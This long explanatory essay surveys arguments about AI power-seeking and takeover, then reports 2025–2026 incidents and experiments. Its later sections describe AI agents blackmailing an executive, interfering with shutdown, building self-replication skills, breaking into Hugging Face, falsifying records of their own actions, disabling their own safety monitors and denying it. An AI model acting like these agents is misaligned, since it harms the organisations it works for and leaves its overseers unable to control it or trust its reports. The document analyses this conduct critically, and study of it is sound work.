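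Carlsmith avoided assuming that machines would be maximisers, and relied instead on their ability to plan and their understanding of power. But he named this as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. A system might plan in some loose sense, but not consistently enough for anyone to predict that it will take power whenever power would help. Grace treats the same uncertainty as a question of quantities. Nobody has measured how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness disaster requires.

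She also questions how long-term the goals would be. A machine that cares only about winning its current timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating money for better chess programs. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train machines with very distant goals. Grace leaves open the empirical question of whether training for short tasks can produce long-term goals anyway.

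Finally, a machine's goals might be flawed but close enough to human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that leaving a single item, such as boredom, out of a list of human values could ruin the future. Grace replies that machine learning doesn't usually produce that kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave it out. The analogy fails if training accidentally creates a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Grace accepts that such a system's goals could be almost anything.

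### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

LeCun's objection is about desire. He argues that AI systems have no evolved urge to dominate. Steven Pinker added that intelligence can exist without any wish to conquer, and gave women as his example.

Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends on their circumstances as well as their character. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A machine that could get power that easily would not need any special ambition to take it. Nor would it need an evolved instinct, since the players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment hoarded ramps without one.

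This answers the claim that only an evolved drive could lead to power-seeking, but not a better version of LeCun's objection, which Carlsmith takes seriously. Evolution often favoured individuals who sought power, whereas developers can train machines not to seek it. The AI system on the electrical grid might have a flawed preference for town A and plan cleverly to satisfy it, but never consider resisting its engineers or hacking.

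Ben Garfinkel, commenting on Carlsmith's report, drew a comparison with people, who rarely consider murder as a way of getting what they want, perhaps because upbringing has taught them not to. Carlsmith is less reassured, because murder seldom serves people's aims anyway. He expects that in a violent, lawless place, people who stood to gain from murder would consider it more often. A machine that understood power and had a goal that power would serve would have to keep overlooking a useful option it could recognise. He calls this "a delicate dance", though he grants that it might be easy to train. To find out who is right, developers would have to train such systems and see what they do when unauthorised power is within easy reach, since philosophical argument can't settle the question.

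### From high scores to control of the scorer

More recent arguments begin with training rather than assuming random goals or inherited drives. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that systems trained like the leading models of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire goals that carry over into situations unlike their training, and pursue those goals by seeking power. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* tells a similar story about a fictional model called Alex. Its developers train it to be competent at many tasks and to behave safely as far as human evaluators can tell, and it ends up trying to overthrow them.

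Christiano made the case again in his first Hinton Lecture, by which time he could point to real systems that cheated. He began by admitting that a conflict between people and programs they wrote themselves would be very peculiar. In the summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that published the lectures, he explains that current training methods produce models that seek high scores. The models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

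Suppose a company trains the agents that run its servers, and scores them by the uptime recorded in a log. The agents can raise their score by keeping the servers running or by editing the log. If an engineer corrects the log every evening, they can raise the score further by hiding their edits from her, and further still by taking away her access. At that point they have gained power over the company's servers, although nobody trained them to want power. They would need only a goal that concerned the score and the ability to see that the engineer was keeping it lower than it could be.

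Cohen (2026) states in *The loss of control of AI* that agents trained to maximise their long-term reward have an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, if they can do so confidently, and that complete control requires blocking human control. Christiano similarly said in a lecture that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then begin to look for ways around them.

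The weakest step in the argument is inferring a machine's goal from the score it was trained on. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but several goals could produce the same behaviour. An agent whose goal is working servers will act the same as one whose goal is a log that shows working servers, as long as the log is accurate. Developers can tell the two apart only when the goals conflict, for instance when a fault in the log makes a broken server look healthy.

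Christiano's main evidence that some agents choose the score is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which he said agents carried out to do well on a test. But according to 80,000 Hours' summary, the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident supports the claim that agents will break rules for a score, but it is still only a prediction that they will go on to fight their overseers.

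An agent whose goal is a high score on today's task has little use for a plan that takes years, which is why Cohen lists "myopia", or short-sightedness, as one of three possible remedies, along with pessimism and imitating humans. He adds that all three appear to make the system less capable, and suggests that countries would have to coordinate to keep developers from abandoning them.

A system that behaves well in ordinary use could still have dangerous goals. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. To do this on purpose, it would need to understand its own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats "situational awareness" as a precondition, meaning that a system knows that it is an AI system and whether it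 is in training or in use. Researchers can test for that knowledge directly and, if a system has it, compare what the system does when it has reason to think someone is watching with what it does when it believes nobody is.

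## Could an AI that sought power win it?

An AI system that wanted power, and hid this from its developers, would still face governments with armies and courts, companies that own the data centres, and people who run the power stations that supply them. In his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano explained how AI systems might overcome these obstacles within a few years. He discussed the danger again in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

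### From automated research to takeover

The scenario starts with AI research, where companies want their models to do the work their engineers do now. If they succeed, each improvement could speed up the next. Good described the same loop in 1965, but Christiano could cite some evidence. BetaKit (2026) reports him saying that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asking what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He thinks the two fields are similar, although machine learning is "messier" and its experiments need more computing power. According to Infobae, he also cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do around 40%.

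Evidence about AI research itself is harder to check because much of the data belongs to Anthropic. In a commentary on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the pace of AI progress seems to have roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. That figure already includes the slowing effect of diminishing returns and limited computing power. Infobae reports that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results.

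Christiano thinks the loop could fit ten years of progress into one. The result could be a vast number of AI systems that think much faster than people and do almost everything better than the best human experts. He expects such systems to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, using drones and robots, and developing new weapons. Hacking is the easiest of these to imagine, because he can already point to complex attacks by AI systems on businesses and governments. AI systems could also persuade people to act for them, or use robots to act without human help.

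El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes a scenario in which the takeover snowballs, as AI systems take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Christiano asks what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 had a failure like the one at Hugging Face. Once they treated people as the main obstacle, they would aim for people to be distracted or to rely on information the systems had already tampered with.

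If AI systems sought power, somebody would presumably try to switch them off, but Christiano expects confusion to get in the way. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he says AI systems could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government took drastic action against them, a person on the street wouldn't know whether the AI systems had caused the trouble or the government or a technology company was abusing AI. A shutdown depends on many people, including data centre owners, police officers and foreign governments, believing the same account of events at about the same time. It would also be expensive for anyone who relied on the systems, especially if competitors kept theirs running.

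Mowshowitz shares most of Christiano's worries, but suspects that many people will not believe the snowball would happen. He says it might stop if the AI systems got their high score and no longer sought to control anything else, if they decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed the problem while they could still fix it. Whether the systems would stop by themselves depends on how far their goals reach, while people's ability to stop them depends more on how quickly the systems gain power. The Hugging Face incident offers little guidance on this because people regained control.

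### What the numbers assume

Christiano attached conditions to his probabilities. He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead and took no precautions that would slow them much. The even odds he gave in his first lecture assumed the fastest possible development and weren't limited to the coming year.

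The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than what the board member said. He was choosing between two rough magnitudes, so 6% or 15% would also fit his words.

Christiano never endorsed a 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover, and dividing 10% by one in three is not a reliable way to estimate that chance. The one in three assumes no slowdown, while the 10% is his estimate for the year as he expects it to go. A takeover might also take longer than a year, or involve systems that fall short of superintelligence.

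Christiano calls any such number "an expression of someone's subjective opinion", because he has neither a quantitative model nor a set of comparable past events. His estimates have also changed a lot. In an earlier interview with Patel, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In the second lecture, he said that within two months he had raised his estimate of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. He told Patel that his most obvious forecasting mistake had been to expect slower progress. The revisions show that he responds to evidence, but they have been so quick that he could lower his estimates within months.

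### A machine that waits

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story of a takeover, which five writers published in April 2025. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (Patel), Alexander explained that company heads were predicting superintelligence within five years and nobody had described the steps in between. The story reaches human-level AI in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028. Alexander admitted that such forecasts usually end with the forecaster "being totally humiliated" when events go differently.

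Like Christiano's scenario, "AI 2027" begins with automated research. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its models to build better models, China steals one of them, and a later model develops goals that nobody intended. The company finds evidence of this and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it does, and builds systems that people can control, while in the other it keeps racing and everybody dies.

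The two accounts differ after the research stage. In Christiano's, AI systems break into things early and people try to stop them, while in the losing ending of *AI 2027*, the system behaves well. As Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* summarizes it, researchers detect some worrying thoughts in the model, but this happens all the time, and the company doesn't want to lose to China. The company spends six more weeks on safety and then releases the model. By 2030 the AI does most people's jobs and advises the remaining workers. It doesn't need to do anything people would object to until robots can run the economy.

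In *AI 2027*, the AI gets most of its power from customers and governments, who hand it over willingly, as the executives did to Asimov's Machines. In Christiano's version, AI systems must defeat people who are resisting, so they must be more capable early on. His version also gives people more warning, because a company can investigate a break-in, whereas the warning in *AI 2027* is disputed evidence from the internals of a model that does excellent work.

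Some people in the industry find the story more plausible than outsiders do. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that many employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind expect something like it, though opinion inside the companies is divided. Their expectations are relevant because they see unreleased models, but the field may also attract people who already believed AI would be this powerful.

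### Does an AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Both stories assume that AI systems with enough power would take power away from people. Bales thinks this assumption needs its own argument. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that AI systems will seek power, get it, and not care about human welfare, and then asks what would follow.

A lot depends on how broad an AI's goals are. Bales compares a stock-trading system that has to advise on a single trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date. The first has no use for vast resources, while the second could always use more and might see even slight human interference as worth removing. Bales thinks it is an open question whether training will produce goals of the second kind.

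Bales next considers why a machine would bother to control people. It might want their labour, or it might fear that they would switch it off. A weak machine couldn't control them, while an extremely strong one would have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. The machine would therefore have to be in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to dominate people and still has a reason to. Bales thinks there may be no such zone, if any machine able to control humanity would already be too strong to need to.

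Even inside the zone, force may be a poor choice. Countries often trade for what others produce because war harms even the winner. A machine that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from whatever AI systems people still controlled. Those systems might be less sophisticated than the attacker but could reduce its advantage. Trading for people's cooperation could take fewer resources and be safer. Bales also suggests that humanity might keep the Earth if its weapons were so destructive that taking the planet would not be worth the damage.

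Bales gives several of the replies himself. If capabilities improve gradually, AI systems will probably enter the Goldilocks zone at some point, even if they later leave it. A machine can also ruin people's lives without seeking control over them. If its goals require enormous amounts of land and energy, it might take what people need to live on, even if those people have become useless and harmless to it. Large enough numbers of systems with modest goals could do the same, and Bales compares them to locusts stripping a field.

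The argument from trade has another weakness. Trade protects people only while they have something to sell, and in *AI 2027* most of them have lost their jobs before the machine turns on them. Trade also doesn't always leave both sides free. Bales mentions critics of China's Belt and Road Initiative, who say it gives China power over the countries it lends to. The AI systems Christiano describes would recruit human allies, possibly on terms those allies found attractive, and use them against everyone else.

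Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals without limits, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. This is a better objection to predictions of human extinction than to predictions of takeover as Christiano defines it. AI systems that wanted only to stop engineers from correcting their scores would almost by definition be in the Goldilocks zone, since their reason for acting would be that the engineers could still interfere.

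### Power that people can withhold

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades without taking control of them. They divide the path to loss of control into two steps, from capability to power and from power to harm. People who fear superintelligence usually think the first step cannot be prevented, so they concentrate on giving the machine good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that step by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power.

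Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to introduce AI cautiously, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching. A hospital, for example, tries new software on less important work before letting it prescribe drugs, even if the software has passed an exam. It keeps a doctor in charge and withdraws the software if patients come to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up the world's resources doing so. They argue that a machine that took instructions so literally would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with a supply chain. Developers can also restrict a system's access, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous technology.

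This account explains convincingly why a clumsy machine would not get far, but it is less reassuring about one that performs well in order to be given bigger tasks. According to Gibbs, Christiano warned in his lectures that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A year of good work on minor tasks might then show only that the system knew good work leads to bigger ones.

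Some machines might also take power that nobody offered, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident. El Diario de Sonora reports that the agents began giving themselves high marks once they controlled parts of the company's own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a company losing control of some servers for a few days is a familiar type of security failure, and that they recommend better security as the remedy.

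The disagreement is partly about which organisations matter. Hospitals, banks and courts may well adopt AI slowly, but AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own models quickly, and both Christiano's scenario and *AI 2027* begin inside an AI company. Slow adoption elsewhere would not help much if a system could get what it needed there, but it would give people time to respond if the system also had to win control of armies, banks and power grids.

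### Power stations, laboratories and other delays

Some work takes time however clever the person or machine doing it. Builders need months to put up a data centre, researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see whether patients recover, and legislatures vote on their own schedules. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on delays like these when they predict that AI will change the world over decades.

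The same problem affects automated research. Suppose that 80% of the time spent on AI research goes to thinking and programming, and the other 20% to waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly, research would go only five times as fast unless somebody also shortened the experiments. To fit ten years of progress into one, the waiting must take up no more than 10% of the original research time.

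Christiano replies that the recent doubling in speed happened despite these delays. But speed could double even if experiments took up almost half of the original time, so the doubling is weak evidence that a tenfold increase is possible. Better models might also design shorter experiments or need fewer of them. Until more of the companies' data is public, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay is avoidable.

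Outside the laboratory, the most obvious constraint on an AI seeking power is its need for electricity. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its power plants and then its data centres. Only a system with very strange goals would accept this. The blog also considers self-replicating molecular machines that could rebuild industry without people, but concedes that they may be physically impossible.

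These are strong reasons to doubt a sudden extinction but weaker reasons to doubt a takeover, because people could go on running the power stations under an AI's control. The AI could pay them, deceive them or, as in *AI 2027*, wait for robots to replace them. In the interview with Patel, Christiano also argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. If so, its lack of experience with the physical world would not hold it back for long.

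Slow institutions delay the adoption of dangerous systems, but they also delay the decision to shut them down. Gibbs reports that Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to having superhuman ability within a few months, which is less time than many governments need to pass a law.

### Would rival systems keep one another in check?

A takeover would be harder if several AI systems of similar strength were competing. Each would have reasons to stop the others from winning, and people might ally with some of them against the rest. Bales gives this as one reason a system might avoid force.

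Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, wants to deliberately create such rivalry among AI systems. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* (Shapira), he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10%. He believes that giving millions of people their own superintelligent assistants would lower it to under 1%. He thinks networks of AI systems checking one another's work, which they could do faster than a person can think, would lower it to under 0.01%.

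The miss rates of several checkers can be multiplied together only if the checkers fail independently. If each of four checkers misses one dangerous plan in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss the same plan one time in 10,000. If all four have the same blind spot, they will miss one in ten, just as a single checker would. Shared blind spots are likely because developers train many models on similar data by similar methods. A model might also recognise a copy of itself and let that copy's plan through.

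Kaplan's interviewer, Liron Shapira, doubted that peaceful systems would survive next to a "Caesar" AI that wanted to conquer everything, because they might be just as intelligent but would spend less of their effort on winning. But police forces and defensive alliances show that peaceful parties can restrain an aggressive one, provided they organise before it grows too strong.

Rival AI systems might also make a deal with one another. Bales says this depends partly on whether people have anything to offer them, and on whether the systems have better ways of cooperating among themselves than with humans. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity loses, the leading American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. A balance of power protects the parties strong enough to affect it, so rivalry among AI systems would protect people only while they remained useful allies.

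### What researchers think

AI Impacts, founded by Katja Grace, surveys AI researchers about these risks and published new results in September 2026. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was a roughly 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it. Scher's institute argues that superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic.

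Small changes in wording affect such figures. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second scenario can't be more likely than the first. The researchers' answers were probably rough estimates.

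Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so their medians don't estimate the chance that AI "kills us all". Someone who expected people to live comfortably under the rule of machines could have answered 50% while thinking extinction very unlikely. And experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting politics or war, both of which a takeover would involve.

Individual researchers differ more widely than a median suggests. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety measures, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton said 10% was not unreasonable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic, expects AI to make the threats from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse but sees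 no credible scenario in which humanity dies out soon. LeCun still dismisses the danger of a takeover. TVW reports that he worries most about a few owners controlling AI, because AI will come to determine what information everyone else receives.

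## What have AI systems done against orders so far?

The researchers in those surveys were mostly guessing about systems nobody had built, but experimenters can already test some of the behaviour those researchers worry about. Since 2025, experimenters have put models in staged situations where obeying an order means failing at a task, and have measured some of the skills a model would need to escape. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations, usually during tests that went wrong.

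### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers let each model read and send email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

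*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary of the results. Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to act like a treacherous employee, and that this came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. It also said it knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic acknowledged that its scenario placed the important facts close together and offered few alternatives, so blackmail may have looked like the obvious next step in a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was a test, and in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. The model may have behaved better when it suspected a test, in which case the 6.5% figure would understate how often it would resort to blackmail in a real situation.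 But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, and a model already inclined to blackmail may have been more likely to write that the situation was real.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into what the animals did. They asked AI researchers to use better control conditions and take more care with words like "wants" and "pretends".

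Newer models do better on the original scenarios. Anthropic reported almost no blackmail from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, but the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. A good score on a well-known test is also weak evidence, because developers know what the test looks like and descriptions of it can end up in training data.

### Switching off in the middle of a task

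Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down before they could finish. The models could alter the program that controlled the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100. Palisade later tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported interference in up to 97% of runs under some conditions.

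Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had simply received conflicting orders, since the instructions told them both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. They repeated the experiment with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, telling them that the shutdown took priority, and the interference disappeared. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the interference but did not stop it in every model.

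A model could produce either result without wanting to survive. If training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, it could remove whatever stops it from finishing, including an off switch. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but here a sentence about priorities often corrected it.

### Skills for self-replication

To stay out of people's reach, an AI system would probably have to copy itself to computers they don't control. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divided this into smaller jobs: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a company, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. It tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. It reached that level in nine groups when only the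 hardest version of each task was counted.

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But a real escape would require completing several of these tasks in a row. A model with an even chance at each of four stages would get through all of them about one time in 16.

The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. They could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. But in December 2025 the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The researchers had told the models to attempt these tasks, so the results show what the models can do but not whether they would choose to do it.

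### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began on 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it couldn't open. Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in shared storage asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own.

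Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the storage service, and OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

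An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, taking over two user accounts and sending odd files to its servers. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face* quotes him as saying that catching this in May could have prevented the later attack. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the May activity and the later attack were part of the same operation.

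The test that resumed in July was ExploitGym. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites the test creators' estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198.

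OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. On 8 July a stuck agent started a new message board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

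The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances on the test. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already active on the message board as it grew. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked the rest out the next day.

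### Why the agents did it

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded from it that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

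The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. METR found that their attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, by looking at records of other test runs, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but METR's is more worrying because an agent that learns how a scorer detects cheating could use that knowledge on every later test, while stolen answers help on only one.

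The agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in about 7% of them. The entries were all small and easy to spot. This resembles the example of the company whose agents edit the uptime log, except that these agents were hiding things from an automated scorer. In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about the records was about the scorer, not human staff.

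METR found that many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, reasoning that the research would be useful and that they should help their peers. These findings partly contradict an earlier account that made the agents sound more innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they may not have considered their work cheating, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

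One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though someone with authority had approved. Other agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few even took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. These agents ran on the same few models, so agents with the same training both refused and took part, depending partly on what they had just read.

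Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe computer systems became more common during a training run that fed into the research model. Some of this behaviour earned reward, which made it more likely to happen again. The July agents came from a model that had trained while the first message board was running.

### How OpenAI found out

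Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

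OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had not extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well they work, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

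A hundredfold reduction would prevent most such attempts, but a large group of agents could still make many. Suppose one agent in ten tries to break into something during a test, and safeguards reduce that to one in a thousand. Among 30,000 agents, 30 would still try, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

METR's investigation has its own limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR warned that the model tended to describe the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The agreed scope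 excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the part of the incident that most resembles a loss of control, so outsiders know least about it.

### Other incidents

Other developers had similar trouble. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an Alibaba model, noticed agents trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and it later disclosed a fourth case. The Hindustan Times reports that in all four, the models had an internet connection by mistake:

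- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its test and couldn't, then got into an outside organisation's system and read someone's personal details.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copying data about the firm's users and erasing some records.
- A research model that Anthropic had not released broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, and then stopped.
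- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real computers installed.

At least two of these models had a legitimate reason to attack something, because the test required it. Opus 4.7 seems to have mistaken a real company for a made-up one, which is dangerous but could happen without the model having any goal of its own. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to excuse as a mistake, since many of the agents wrote that they were going beyond their task.

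In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models under test had tried social engineering, which means manipulating people to get something from them. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts also depend on how often each model had the opportunity, so they don't show that Mythos 5 is more manipulative.

Some failures occurred in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, describes letting some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model's persistence led to failures that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access until it had added monitoring. In September OpenAI published six more reports of worrying behaviour. An unreleased model had written in its own notes that it should disregard its normal constraints,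 and another agent had uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation.

Two cases from October are more troubling because they involved monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that had orders not to send messages on the company's chat app. While repairing a testing system, it treated that order as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. The first case could easily be a misread order. The false denial in the second is harder to explain that way, although models also make false statements about their work when there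 is nothing to hide.

The list of known cases is probably incomplete. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in October the company disclosed further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover them until months after they happened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the lawsuit's claims.

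Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI wasn't sure what caused the behaviour, but thought it might be a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

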